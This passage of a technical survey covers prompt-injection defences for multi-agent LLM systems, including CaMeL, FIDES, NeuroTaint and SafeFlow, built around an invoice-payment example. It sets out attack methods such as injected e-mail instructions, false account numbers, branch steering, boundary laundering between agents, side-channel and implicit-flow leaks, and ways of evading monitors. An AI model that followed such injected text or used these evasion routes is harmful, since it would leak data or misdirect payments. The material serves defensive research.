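The interpreter attaches these capabilities as it runs the program:

| Value | Source | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| `"S-42"` and `"PO-118"` | The employee's request | Anyone |
| `order` | The company's order system | The company and its bank |
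| `email` | An outside sender | The company, its bank and the sender |
| `invoice` | An outside sender, through the quarantined model | The company, its bank and the sender |

The policy for `pay` requires the account number to come from the supplier register. If it comes from anywhere else, an employee has to approve the payment.

Suppose the e-mail contains an instruction to forward all the company's invoices to another address. This attack fails however persuasive the wording is, because the program has no step that sends e-mail. Even if the quarantined model follows the instruction, it can only return an amount and an account number.

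An e-mail that contains a false account number but no instruction gets further. The quarantined model copies the number into `invoice.account`, and a plain dual-LLM assistant would then pay the attacker. *CapLite* (2026), which describes a related defence, notes that an injection can still choose the arguments of planned calls in any system that only fixes the plan in advance. CaMeL's policy catches the false number because the capabilities show that it came from an outside sender.

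The program would be better if it took the account number from the register:

```python
account = get_registered_account("S-42")
```

The false number would then have no effect. But the e-mail would still supply the amount in the `if` condition, so an attacker could block the payment with a wrong amount, or trigger it early with the right one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). A policy could refuse any payment that depends on a condition involving outside text, but then every invoice payment would need an employee's approval.

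### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central property control-flow integrity, meaning that an agent's actions stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a branch. This holds for any injection, including new kinds, and does not require either model to recognise an attack.

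CaMeL requires the request to be trustworthy, since an e-mail pasted into it could influence the planner, as it could influence PatchBoard's Architect. The tool descriptions have to be trustworthy too. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that a malicious description can influence the planner before any tool has run. The planner also has to write a sensible program, since the interpreter will also run a bad one.

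CaMeL's protection of data flow is weaker because it depends on the policies and on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound, and that its developers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024 to test agents against prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank account and travel booking. It also has attacker goals, such as sending a malicious link to another user. The benchmark plants injections in the text that tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met.

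Estimates of the share of tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts it at 67 per cent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, adapted CaMeL's published code to its own test set-up. There, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (30 per cent) and the rival system completed 59. Without CaMeL, the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed 71 per cent of tasks on average, and the strongest, GPT-5.5, completed 89 per cent.

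Differences in models and policies may explain much of this variation. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's task success in the banking setting. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, and success still fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. So part of the loss comes from planning without seeing any data, and this part seems to shrink as models improve.

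In the *SecureClaw* comparison, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. For attacks of the same kind, the true success rate is therefore below about 0.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. However, AgentDojo's attacks have become a weak test. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a multi-agent version of the benchmark without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general robustness, because attackers who adapt have broken every frontier model so far in large-scale tests. For attacks that try to add an action, CaMeL's design is therefore better evidence of security than its benchmark score.

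Neither is enough against attacks that corrupt a value unless the policies are good. Girrens and Wang tested SPA, another system that plans first, with and without checks on data flow. The checks reduced successful attacks from 4 of 949, all in the banking setting, to none, but they also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Tallam and Miller suggest reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary code instead of the quarantined model. They say this can cut token use by up to half, based on unpublished internal tests. Ordinary code would work well for invoices in a standard electronic format, and a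 conventional parser cannot follow an injected instruction.

### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL works poorly when the next step depends on text the agent hasn't read yet. Suppose the supplier's e-mail says that the invoice is now on a web portal, or that a credit note reduces the amount owed. An ordinary agent would add a step after reading this, but CaMeL can take that step only if the plan already provides for it. CaMeL's design rules out tasks such as "do whatever the supplier's e-mail asks", because they require taking instructions from untrusted text.

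Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures they saw on ordinary tasks to fixing the plan too early. The planner also has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add the exact format of every tool's results to the tool descriptions. In some runs, an agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, and the program continued with it. In the invoice example, a search might return last month's invoice because this month's has not arrived. The program would treat it as the current one unless the planner had included a date check.

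One reply is that the planner can prepare for more possibilities. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, where almost every step seems to depend on what is visible. Their planner writes a program that repeatedly observes the screen, checks a prediction about it and acts, with alternatives if the prediction is wrong. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On 60 tasks, they solved 35 within three attempts, while CaMeL without this method solved 11. With larger commercial models, the design retained up to 57 per cent of the undefended agents' performance, given five attempts per task.

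More branches in a plan also give an attacker more choices to influence. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, which their plans routinely dismiss, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. They then tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, but neither defence stopped all the attacks. The attacker still could not make the agent do anything outside the plan, but a general-purpose plan for using a computer allows many clicks that an attacker could misdirect.

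Another option is to let the planner revise its plan after reading untrusted text, which gives up part of the guarantee. In *CapLite*, 53 attacks (0.7 per cent) succeeded when the planner could add actions after seeing tool results. That rate may be acceptable for calendar entries, but an attacker who can send thousands of invoices needs only one to succeed.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals information without an explicit transfer that a policy would check. Tallam and Miller describe three. If a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. An error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value reveals that value to anyone who sees the error. A program's running time can also reveal information about a secret. Tallam and Miller propose limiting loops that depend on secrets, returning errors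 as ordinary values, and making sensitive operations always take the same time. These techniques are established, but the paper does not test them in CaMeL.

Garby and colleagues found a more specific flaw in how CaMeL tracks values. The following program adapts their example to the highest price the company would pay the supplier:

```python
low = True
high = True
if max_price > 5000:
    low = False
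if low:
    high = False
if high:
    send_email(supplier, "They would pay over 5,000")
```

If `max_price` is 6,000, the first condition sets `low` to false, and the interpreter marks `low` as secret because the change depended on a secret. The program then skips the line that would change `high`. Since the interpreter raises a variable's label only when it runs the assignment, `high` stays public, and the policy allows the e-mail. If `max_price` is 4,000, `high` becomes false and no e-mail goes out. The supplier can therefore tell whether `max_price` is above or below 5,000.

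An attacker who can only send e-mail cannot add these lines, because the planner writes the program without reading any e-mail. The flaw matters more if the planner happens to write code with this structure or the user is the attacker.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak secrets through retries. It runs inside a loop that retries failed attempts, and nothing tracks the information passing through that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. They propose a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that its labels follow every value, though the proofs don't cover leaks through whether a program finishes. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

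### Writing policies and approving exceptions

Someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. According to Tallam and Miller, organisations with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend a central set of rules in a dedicated policy language, with shared modules for common requirements. This makes policies easier to test and review, but someone still has to decide what each tool should allow.

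A policy for payments is fairly easy to write because the supplier register already lists the acceptable accounts. Policies are harder to write for other tools, such as one that clicks at a particular point on a screen, because the same click might close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues both tested their extensions of CaMeL without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. The tests therefore measure the protection of control flow but give little evidence about whether a company could write policies that protect its data without blocking its work.

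When a policy is too strict, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action. But people who get many such requests start approving them without reading them. The CaMeL paper lists this fatigue among its limitations, and Willison observes that even security experts make mistakes when they are tired. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of control. Reading public data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible actions such as bank transfers would need the full policy check and approval through more than one means of identification.

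Fewer requests should help, but the employee also needs a way to judge each one. CaMeL can show that a new account number came from an e-mail, but not whether it is correct. The employee would still have to call the supplier to check, using a phone number that didn't come from the same e-mail.

### Use in practice

It is unclear how widely companies use CaMeL in production. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that research has converged on deterministic enforcement outside the model, with CaMeL as one example. Google has published research code, and several groups have built on it. C1, a vendor of agent software, says in *splitting ai agents to contain prompt injection* that it separates agents from one another and is "watching" CaMeL. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, described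 CaMeL in 2025 as a prototype that still needed work before businesses could use it.

CaMeL would probably be easiest to adopt for routine tasks. A company that pays invoices the same way every day can document its tools, reuse a reviewed plan and write a few strict policies, while an assistant that has to handle any request would need new plans and many more policies.

### When several agents each write a plan

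Suppose the research, bookkeeping and payments agents each run CaMeL separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this does not make the team as safe as each agent is alone. In their experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the information, and a notification agent had tools for sending messages. The database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address.

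This instruction never reached the planners of the coordinating agent and the database agent, so their programs stayed the same. But the coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. Each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so the notification agent's planner received the summary as part of a trusted request. It wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then e-mailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

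In any team where one agent calls another and some tool returns untrusted data, some request provably lets that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can carry out simple requests that pass one tool's result to another. It does not show that every request is dangerous, and running CaMeL on each agent blocked another attack in all five trials of that attack.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two parts. In the invoice example, the bookkeeping agent's program might contain:

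```python
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the supplier using the given values.",
    variables={"supplier": "S-42",
               "amount": invoice.amount,
               "account": invoice.account})
```

The payments agent's planner receives only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, such as one with the invoice text pasted in. Variables passed to the payments agent keep their capabilities, so its policy can still identify the account number as coming from an outside sender.

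The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among two to four agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
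| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Successful attacks were rare, but the benchmark was designed for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the team worked could target the boundary between agents. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task success by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. It also has the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking, so the interpreter might fail to detect that a message depends on untrusted data.

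### When planners share a memory

Multi-CaMeL assumes that agents form a hierarchy and communicate only when one calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory to future work. Shared memory is harder to handle because a planner may need to read it before writing a plan, which could expose the planner to an injection that another agent stored there days earlier.

Girrens and Wang address this for a single agent that stores data between requests. In their example, a user asks the agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, then on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA shows Tuesday's planner only a description of the saved data, which gives its format, its purpose and the request that produced it. The planner can then refer to the invoice without reading it. When the program runs, it retrieves the saved values with their original trust and secrecy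 labels, so an account number that was untrusted on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday.

To test SPA, Girrens and Wang divided AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of two to five requests. With label checks on, the agent retrieved the saved result in 90 per cent of the cases where one was available, so hiding the contents from the planner did little to prevent reuse. But the checks reduced task success from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent, mainly because they blocked actions that used outside data. The attack results are less informative, because only 0.6 per cent of attacks succeeded even when the planner could read the saved values. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their attack was a weak test of injections that are stored in memory and take effect later.

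A team of agents would also have to protect the descriptions. In SPA, the agent's own planner writes them without seeing untrusted data. If the research agent can write descriptions that the payments agent's planner reads, an attacker who controls the research agent can put an instruction in them. CaMeL also doesn't protect the compromised agent itself, because an attacker who controls its planner can write any program the policies allow.

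A shared record could show planners only fields with a fixed set of values instead of free-text descriptions, much like the exception in Willison's original pattern. For example, the payments agent's planner could safely read PatchBoard's `approved` field, because a true-or-false value cannot contain an instruction.

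## Tracking trust labels across agents: FIDES and label creep

CaMeL fixes its plan before reading the supplier's e-mail, so it struggles when the next step depends on what the e-mail contains. FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets an agent choose each step as it goes. Ordinary software labels the data the agent reads, works out a label for whatever the agent produces from it, and refuses any action whose labels break a rule. This technique, called information-flow control, is decades older than LLMs, and CaMeL's capabilities are one form of it.

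### Labels, joins and noninterference

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning arranged labels in a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a lowest label at or above both. Information may move up the order but not down. If "secret" sits above "public", for example, public data may enter a secret file, but no secret data may enter a public file. Kenneth Biba's integrity rule, also from the 1970s, applies the same idea to trust. It puts "untrusted" above "trusted", so a document that takes in trusted data may be untrusted, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted document.

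The lowest label at or above two others is their join, written ⊔. Anything made from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

If the bookkeeping agent writes a note based on a trusted order and an untrusted e-mail, the note is untrusted. A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers, and the join of two such labels contains only the readers on both lists. If purchasing and accounts may read a contract, and accounts and the warehouse may read an order, only accounts may read a summary of both.

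The strongest property that labels can aim for is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. With the labels public and secret, a program satisfies it if changing the secret inputs never changes the public outputs. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two stores of data hold the same public values. Then a program P satisfies noninterference if

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂).

Suppose the highest price the company would pay is secret and a note to the supplier is public. A program that copies the price into the note breaks noninterference. A program that writes "We can negotiate" only if the price is above 5,000 euros also breaks it, even though it doesn't copy the price. For trust, the equivalent property is that changing an untrusted e-mail never changes a trusted value, such as the account the company pays.

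### How FIDES labels an agent's work

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels the context in an ordinary agent loop, which consists of the user's request, earlier messages and tool results. The context's label is the join of its parts' labels, and everything the model outputs gets the same label. This is cautious, because the model may have ignored most of what it read, but nobody has a reliable way to tell which inputs shaped a particular output.

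With this rule alone, one e-mail would make the context untrusted for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore checks whether showing the model each field in a tool's result would raise the context's label. If it would, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, as in Willison's dual-LLM pattern. Unlike that pattern, FIDES hides only the fields that would raise the label. An agent looking at bank transactions might see the amounts and dates but not the subject lines, which strangers can write.

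When the agent needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, which raises the context's label, or it can question a quarantined model, like CaMeL's, that must answer in a fixed format such as yes or no. FIDES adds the format to the label because a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted e-mail leaves much less room for an attack than a paragraph does. A policy can then let an agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted text.

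These labels record the format of an answer but don't count the answers. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so an agent could work out a ten-digit account number by asking 34 yes-or-no questions about an e-mail, and the label would still be yes-or-no. A policy that relies on the format should also limit the number of questions.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

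- A tool with serious consequences may run only if the join of all these labels is trusted.
- A tool that sends data out may run only if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

The second rule limits what a message can reveal, but it does not by itself stop an injected instruction from triggering one. Policies can also set different requirements for different arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

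In the published FIDES algorithm, the language model only proposes a call, and the surrounding code refuses it if the policy check fails. This does not match the claim in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the model.

### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES does not provide noninterference. Costa and colleagues show that its label tracking can enforce a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the effect that one particular sequence of tool calls has on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

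d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

This rules out copying the secret price into the note, but the agent could still write "We can negotiate" only when the price is high. The definition takes the sequence of calls as given, so it does not cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of sequence or from timing. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would in practice forbid any call that might write public data after any call that might have read a secret, which would make most agents useless.

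The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the user's request, the tool descriptions and the language model are trustworthy. FIDES therefore protects against an attacker who plants text for the agent to read, but not against one who controls the agent's model. A compromised model could write a false account number without reading anything untrusted, and FIDES would label the number as trusted.

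### Results with and without the checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded they were not real violations.

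The zeros are weak evidence of how well a company could label its own data. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every attack in the test. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

The checks also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

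| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, hiding variables let FIDES complete 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, because GPT-4o had trouble using variables and the checks did not hold the ordinary agent back. The travel policy allows many tools to run even after an agent has read untrusted data. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, and its average lead grew to 16 points. These tests did not enforce answer formats, so they do not show how much constrained inspection would add.

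Many banking failures were intended. A typical task asks the agent to read a bill from a file and follow what it says, which the policy forbids. In another task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines, and the model guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading any of them. The check correctly allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

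### An untrusted account number reaches the payments agent

Costa and colleagues tested single agents. Protecting the invoice team would require every agent to run FIDES and the shared memory to store a label with each field. The formal model of FIDES already covers labels in memory, because anything a tool writes to a store gets a label derived from the call and from what the tool read.

Suppose the approval tool accepts a decision based on one untrusted yes-or-no answer. The payment tool accepts the resulting approval but requires a trusted account number. The supplier's e-mail contains a false account number.

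| Step | What happens | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The research agent fetches the e-mail, and FIDES hides the text in a variable | E-mail: untrusted; the agent's context: still trusted |
| 2 | The quarantined model extracts the amount and account number, and the research agent saves both without seeing them | Both fields: untrusted |
| 3 | The bookkeeping agent asks whether the amount matches the order and inspects the answer | Answer: untrusted, yes or no |
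| 4 | The bookkeeping agent approves the invoice | Approval: untrusted, yes or no |
| 5 | The payments agent proposes to pay the order's amount to the hidden account number | Amount: trusted; account: untrusted |
| 6 | The policy check refuses the call | No payment |

The number kept its label from the e-mail when it was copied into the shared memory, so neither the second nor the third agent needed to notice anything odd about it. But the check would also block the correct number from a genuine invoice, so here too the agent should take the number from the supplier register.

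Label tracking fails if an agent can edit its own labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore places the labels, and the software that propagates and enforces them, inside the trusted computing base.

### Label creep

Suppose the bookkeeping agent opens the e-mail instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Its context becomes untrusted, and so does everything it writes afterwards, including approvals of invoices from other suppliers. If the payments agent reads one of the bookkeeping agent's notes, its own context becomes untrusted too. The policy may soon refuse every payment, even though nobody has attacked the company. This problem, called label creep, arises because each join can raise a label and nothing lowers it again.

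Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce the problem. Their simulator, which contains no LLMs, generates random tasks and divides each task's tool calls among agents. Some calls need the results of others. Most experiments used the same 1,000 tasks of 20 calls. The labels are low and high sensitivity, and certain calls introduce the high one. An agent that receives or passes on anything with a high label keeps that label for the rest of the task.

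Lost usefulness is measured as the share of tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one. This only approximates blocked work, since a real policy would allow some of these calls. The simulator uses secrecy labels, but trust labels would spread in the same way.

The arrangement of the agents made a clear difference. In a star, every message passes through a central agent, which passes on a high label to every agent it serves once it has handled something sensitive. In a mesh, each agent can send results directly to the agent that needs them. Gregory and colleagues compared each arrangement with an ideal one that has exactly the direct links a task requires. With four sensitive calls out of 20 and five agents making the calls, the mesh matched the ideal, while the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal, a hierarchy of managers lost about 4 more, and a ring lost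 about 3 more.

Across arrangements, the loss fell as the density of links rose (rank correlation −0.96) and grew with the average number of steps between two agents (correlation 0.87). These figures come from only nine arrangements, five of them random networks, so the direction is more reliable than the exact values. The simulator's rules also make the direction almost inevitable, because a longer route exposes more agents to the label.

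Spreading the same tasks over more agents, up to 20, reduced the loss because each agent's memory is separate. But more agents also mean more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190. Sparser random networks performed almost as well as the mesh, including one type with 70 per cent fewer links on average. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement but widened the gap between the poorer arrangements and the ideal.

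These results suggest that the invoice team would do better with an agent that only reads outside mail and sends its findings directly to the agent that needs them. The simulator has no shared memory, but the same reasoning applies there. A record with one label for all its fields would behave like the agent at the centre of the star, because one untrusted field would cause every agent that read any part of the record to be labelled untrusted. Labelling each field separately avoids this.

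No arrangement of agents can remove a label from a step that actually depends on labelled data. The payment depends on the approval, which depends on the invoice, so the payment would inherit the invoice's label even if the company put an agent between each pair of steps or removed every agent but one. Even the ideal arrangement therefore lost some usefulness. Gregory and colleagues did not model hidden variables, which let agents pass data along without reading it. These would help, but an agent usually has to act on the data's contents at some point.

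### Lowering a label on purpose

The remaining remedy is to relax labels under controlled conditions. Declassification lowers a secrecy label, for example when the company decides to publish a price. Endorsement raises a trust label, for example when an employee has confirmed an account number by phone. Both are deliberate exceptions, and a careless one can undo the protection labels provide.

Garby and colleagues designed an agent language with an endorsement operation that can turn an untrusted value into a trusted one but cannot make a secret value public. If untrusted data decided whether the program reached the operation, the result stays untrusted. The contents of an untrusted e-mail therefore cannot make it trusted, even if the program is written to endorse e-mails that contain the word "verified".

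*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that limits each release of data to one exact message from one agent to one destination. A release works once and is tied to the versions of the source data and the policy. If an employee approves sending a contract to the bank, that approval does not cover a later version of the contract. The paper does not claim noninterference, and the runtime cannot control what the recipient does with the data.

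*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* instead gives the decision to a separate LLM call, which receives the protected records and the proposed output and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED. The agent cannot argue with this checker, and the checker can recognise that a message is harmless even when the agent that wrote it has read a secret. The surrounding code reliably enforces the checker's answer, so the protection depends on the checker's judgement. If the checker misses a secret in a reworded sentence, the secret leaks.

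Another approach tries to avoid unnecessary labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which inputs influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those inputs alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. If the untrusted e-mail made no difference to a note about delivery times, the agent could rewrite the note without the e-mail in its context.

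### NeuroTaint: the complaint that labels miss too much

Label creep means that labels spread too far. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that tracking explicit data flows misses much of the influence untrusted text has on an agent. The paper gives three cases.

- An agent paraphrases a malicious web page, so the harmful content reaches a report without any of the original wording.
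- A false search result tells an agent to upload its results to an outside address first. The agent does so, although no text from the search result appears in what it uploads.
- An agent stores a confidential forecast in memory, and days later, in another session, it retrieves the forecast and puts it in a report.

Their system, NeuroTaint, reads the log of a finished run and builds a graph of where each piece of data came from, including data that passed through memory. For each sensitive action, it then checks for traces of outside content, first by looking for exact matches and shared strings, then by comparing meaning using embeddings (numerical representations of text). If it finds nothing, it has an LLM judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the outside content had been neutral.

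To test this, the researchers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Outside content influences a sensitive action in half of the scenarios.

| Result on TaintBench | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Influence correctly detected | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| Detected when the influence changed only the agent's decision | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
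| Detected across sessions or agents | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The baseline looks for known paths from a source tool to a sensitive tool, whereas the FIDES that Costa and colleagues describe labels the whole context, so a paraphrase of an untrusted page is also untrusted. The false search result would make the context untrusted too, and the upload would fail the check. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may point to a problem with the set-up.

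The third case is a danger for any system that tracks labels. If the shared memory saves the forecast but not its label, the agent that retrieves the forecast cannot tell where it came from. NeuroTaint and SPA both solve this by storing the label beside the content.

Much of the disagreement arises because FIDES tracks whether untrusted text could have influenced an action, while NeuroTaint estimates whether it did. If an agent reads a web page and then writes a report that the page did not influence, TaintBench counts a warning as a false alarm, whereas FIDES deliberately treats the report as untrusted. NeuroTaint can therefore avoid much of the label creep that FIDES causes, but it gives up certainty. It missed 13 of 200 cases, mostly where the content had been paraphrased several times. It also raised an alarm in all 14 harmless scenarios where the output merely shared a topic with an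 outside source.

An attacker could look for wording that NeuroTaint misses, or try to mislead the LLM that judges influence, since that LLM reads the attacker's text. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to NeuroTaint. NeuroTaint also audits a run only after it has finished, so it could help the company find out how a false account number reached the payments agent, but it could not stop the payment.

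### SafeFlow: letting a model assign the labels

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs to infer data flows while a team of agents is still working. It is designed to catch harmful tasks whose individual steps look innocent. In the paper's example, one agent reads a configuration file, a second extracts an access token from it, and a third prepares to e-mail the token to an outside address. SafeFlow holds the e-mail while it examines the whole chain, finds a path from a credential to an outside recipient, and blocks the e-mail.

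An LLM helps assign labels such as "credential access" or "external send" to the original request. LLMs also plan the subtasks and summarise what each agent is doing. Fixed rules then carry the labels along the links between agents and decide whether to release the action. The LLMs cannot remove a label or authorise a release. Dai and colleagues call this "conditional determinism", meaning that the same records always lead to the same decision, but the LLMs may produce different records on another run.

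On 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent. The agents still completed 89 to 92 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 94 to 97 per cent without a defence. Checking a harmful workflow took an average of 3.7 extra LLM calls and about nine seconds. When attackers tried to hide the evidence, for example by disguising the tool or its target, an average of 22.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. One general-purpose jailbreak raised the rate to 32.3 per cent.

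SafeFlow did better than the other three defences in the comparison, all of which rely on LLMs to judge prompts or pending actions. But one in eight attacks still got through without any special effort to evade SafeFlow, and the fixed rules could not prevent this. They release a message containing a credential if the model fails to label the credential as sensitive or if a link is missing from the log.

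The choice of labels also matters. SafeFlow's standard set has seven labels, none specifically for payments. An extended set of 14 includes one for financial transfers, with a rule that requires an authorised account and amount. With the extended set, the average attack success rate fell to 8.9 per cent, while the share of harmless tasks that SafeFlow wrongly blocked rose from 5.9 to 7.4 per cent.

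A company could use inferred labels and still keep a guarantee if the model could only add restrictions. The mail tool would mark every outside e-mail as untrusted, with no way for the model to change that label, and the payment check would always require a trusted account number. The model could mark other data as untrusted too, such as an entry in the supplier register copied from an old e-mail. A mistake by the model might delay a payment, but it could not make the account number in an outside e-mail trusted.

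## Checking tool calls and withdrawing tools after untrusted reading

FIDES has to label everything an agent handles. A simpler component can detect when an agent opens untrusted text and withdraw its dangerous tools from then on. For example, a research agent that has opened the supplier's e-mail could still write to the shared memory but could no longer send e-mail or fetch web pages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* calls this a fence. It works like FIDES's rule for tools with serious consequences, except that it uses a single label for the agent's whole context.

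### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference would forbid an assistant from sending its user's calendar to a stranger, even if the user wants it to answer meeting requests from anyone. Relative security instead isolates what an injected instruction adds, by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted text.

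Write Act(r) for the untrusted text the attacker supplies in run r, and Obs(r) for what the attacker sees. Two runs with different secrets s₁ and s₂ form a leak if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) but Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

The attacker sent the same text both times, so the difference reveals something about the secrets. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs form a leak, the reference agent also has two runs that form a leak with the same pair of secrets.

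The reference agent may receive a different e-mail from the one the assistant receives. Suppose an attacker writes "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys. The reference agent would ignore that instruction, but it would send the same calendar in reply to a genuine meeting request, so the attacker has gained nothing. If the attacker also asks for a password reset code and the assistant sends it, the assistant fails the test, because no e-mail would make the reference agent send the code.

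This definition can be too lenient. Suppose the plan is for the agent to let anyone guess a secret number and to reply "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes it reveal the whole number. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two possible numbers, the plan allows a guess that would tell them apart. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects this agent because it requires that the reference agent's e-mail not depend on the secrets.

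### The fence theorem

The theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, in the stricter sense too, under these conditions:

- A trusted interpreter runs a plan that was complete before the agent read anything untrusted.
- At the first untrusted read, before the text reaches the model, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. It never grants any of them back.
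- Each injected instruction produces a single tool call, and the agent does not store the result.
- The model obeys injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance, which cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that reach it, but not their timing or any refused calls. The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one untrusted read and the next.
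- The run ends. If it might not, the model must not go on obeying injected instructions for ever.
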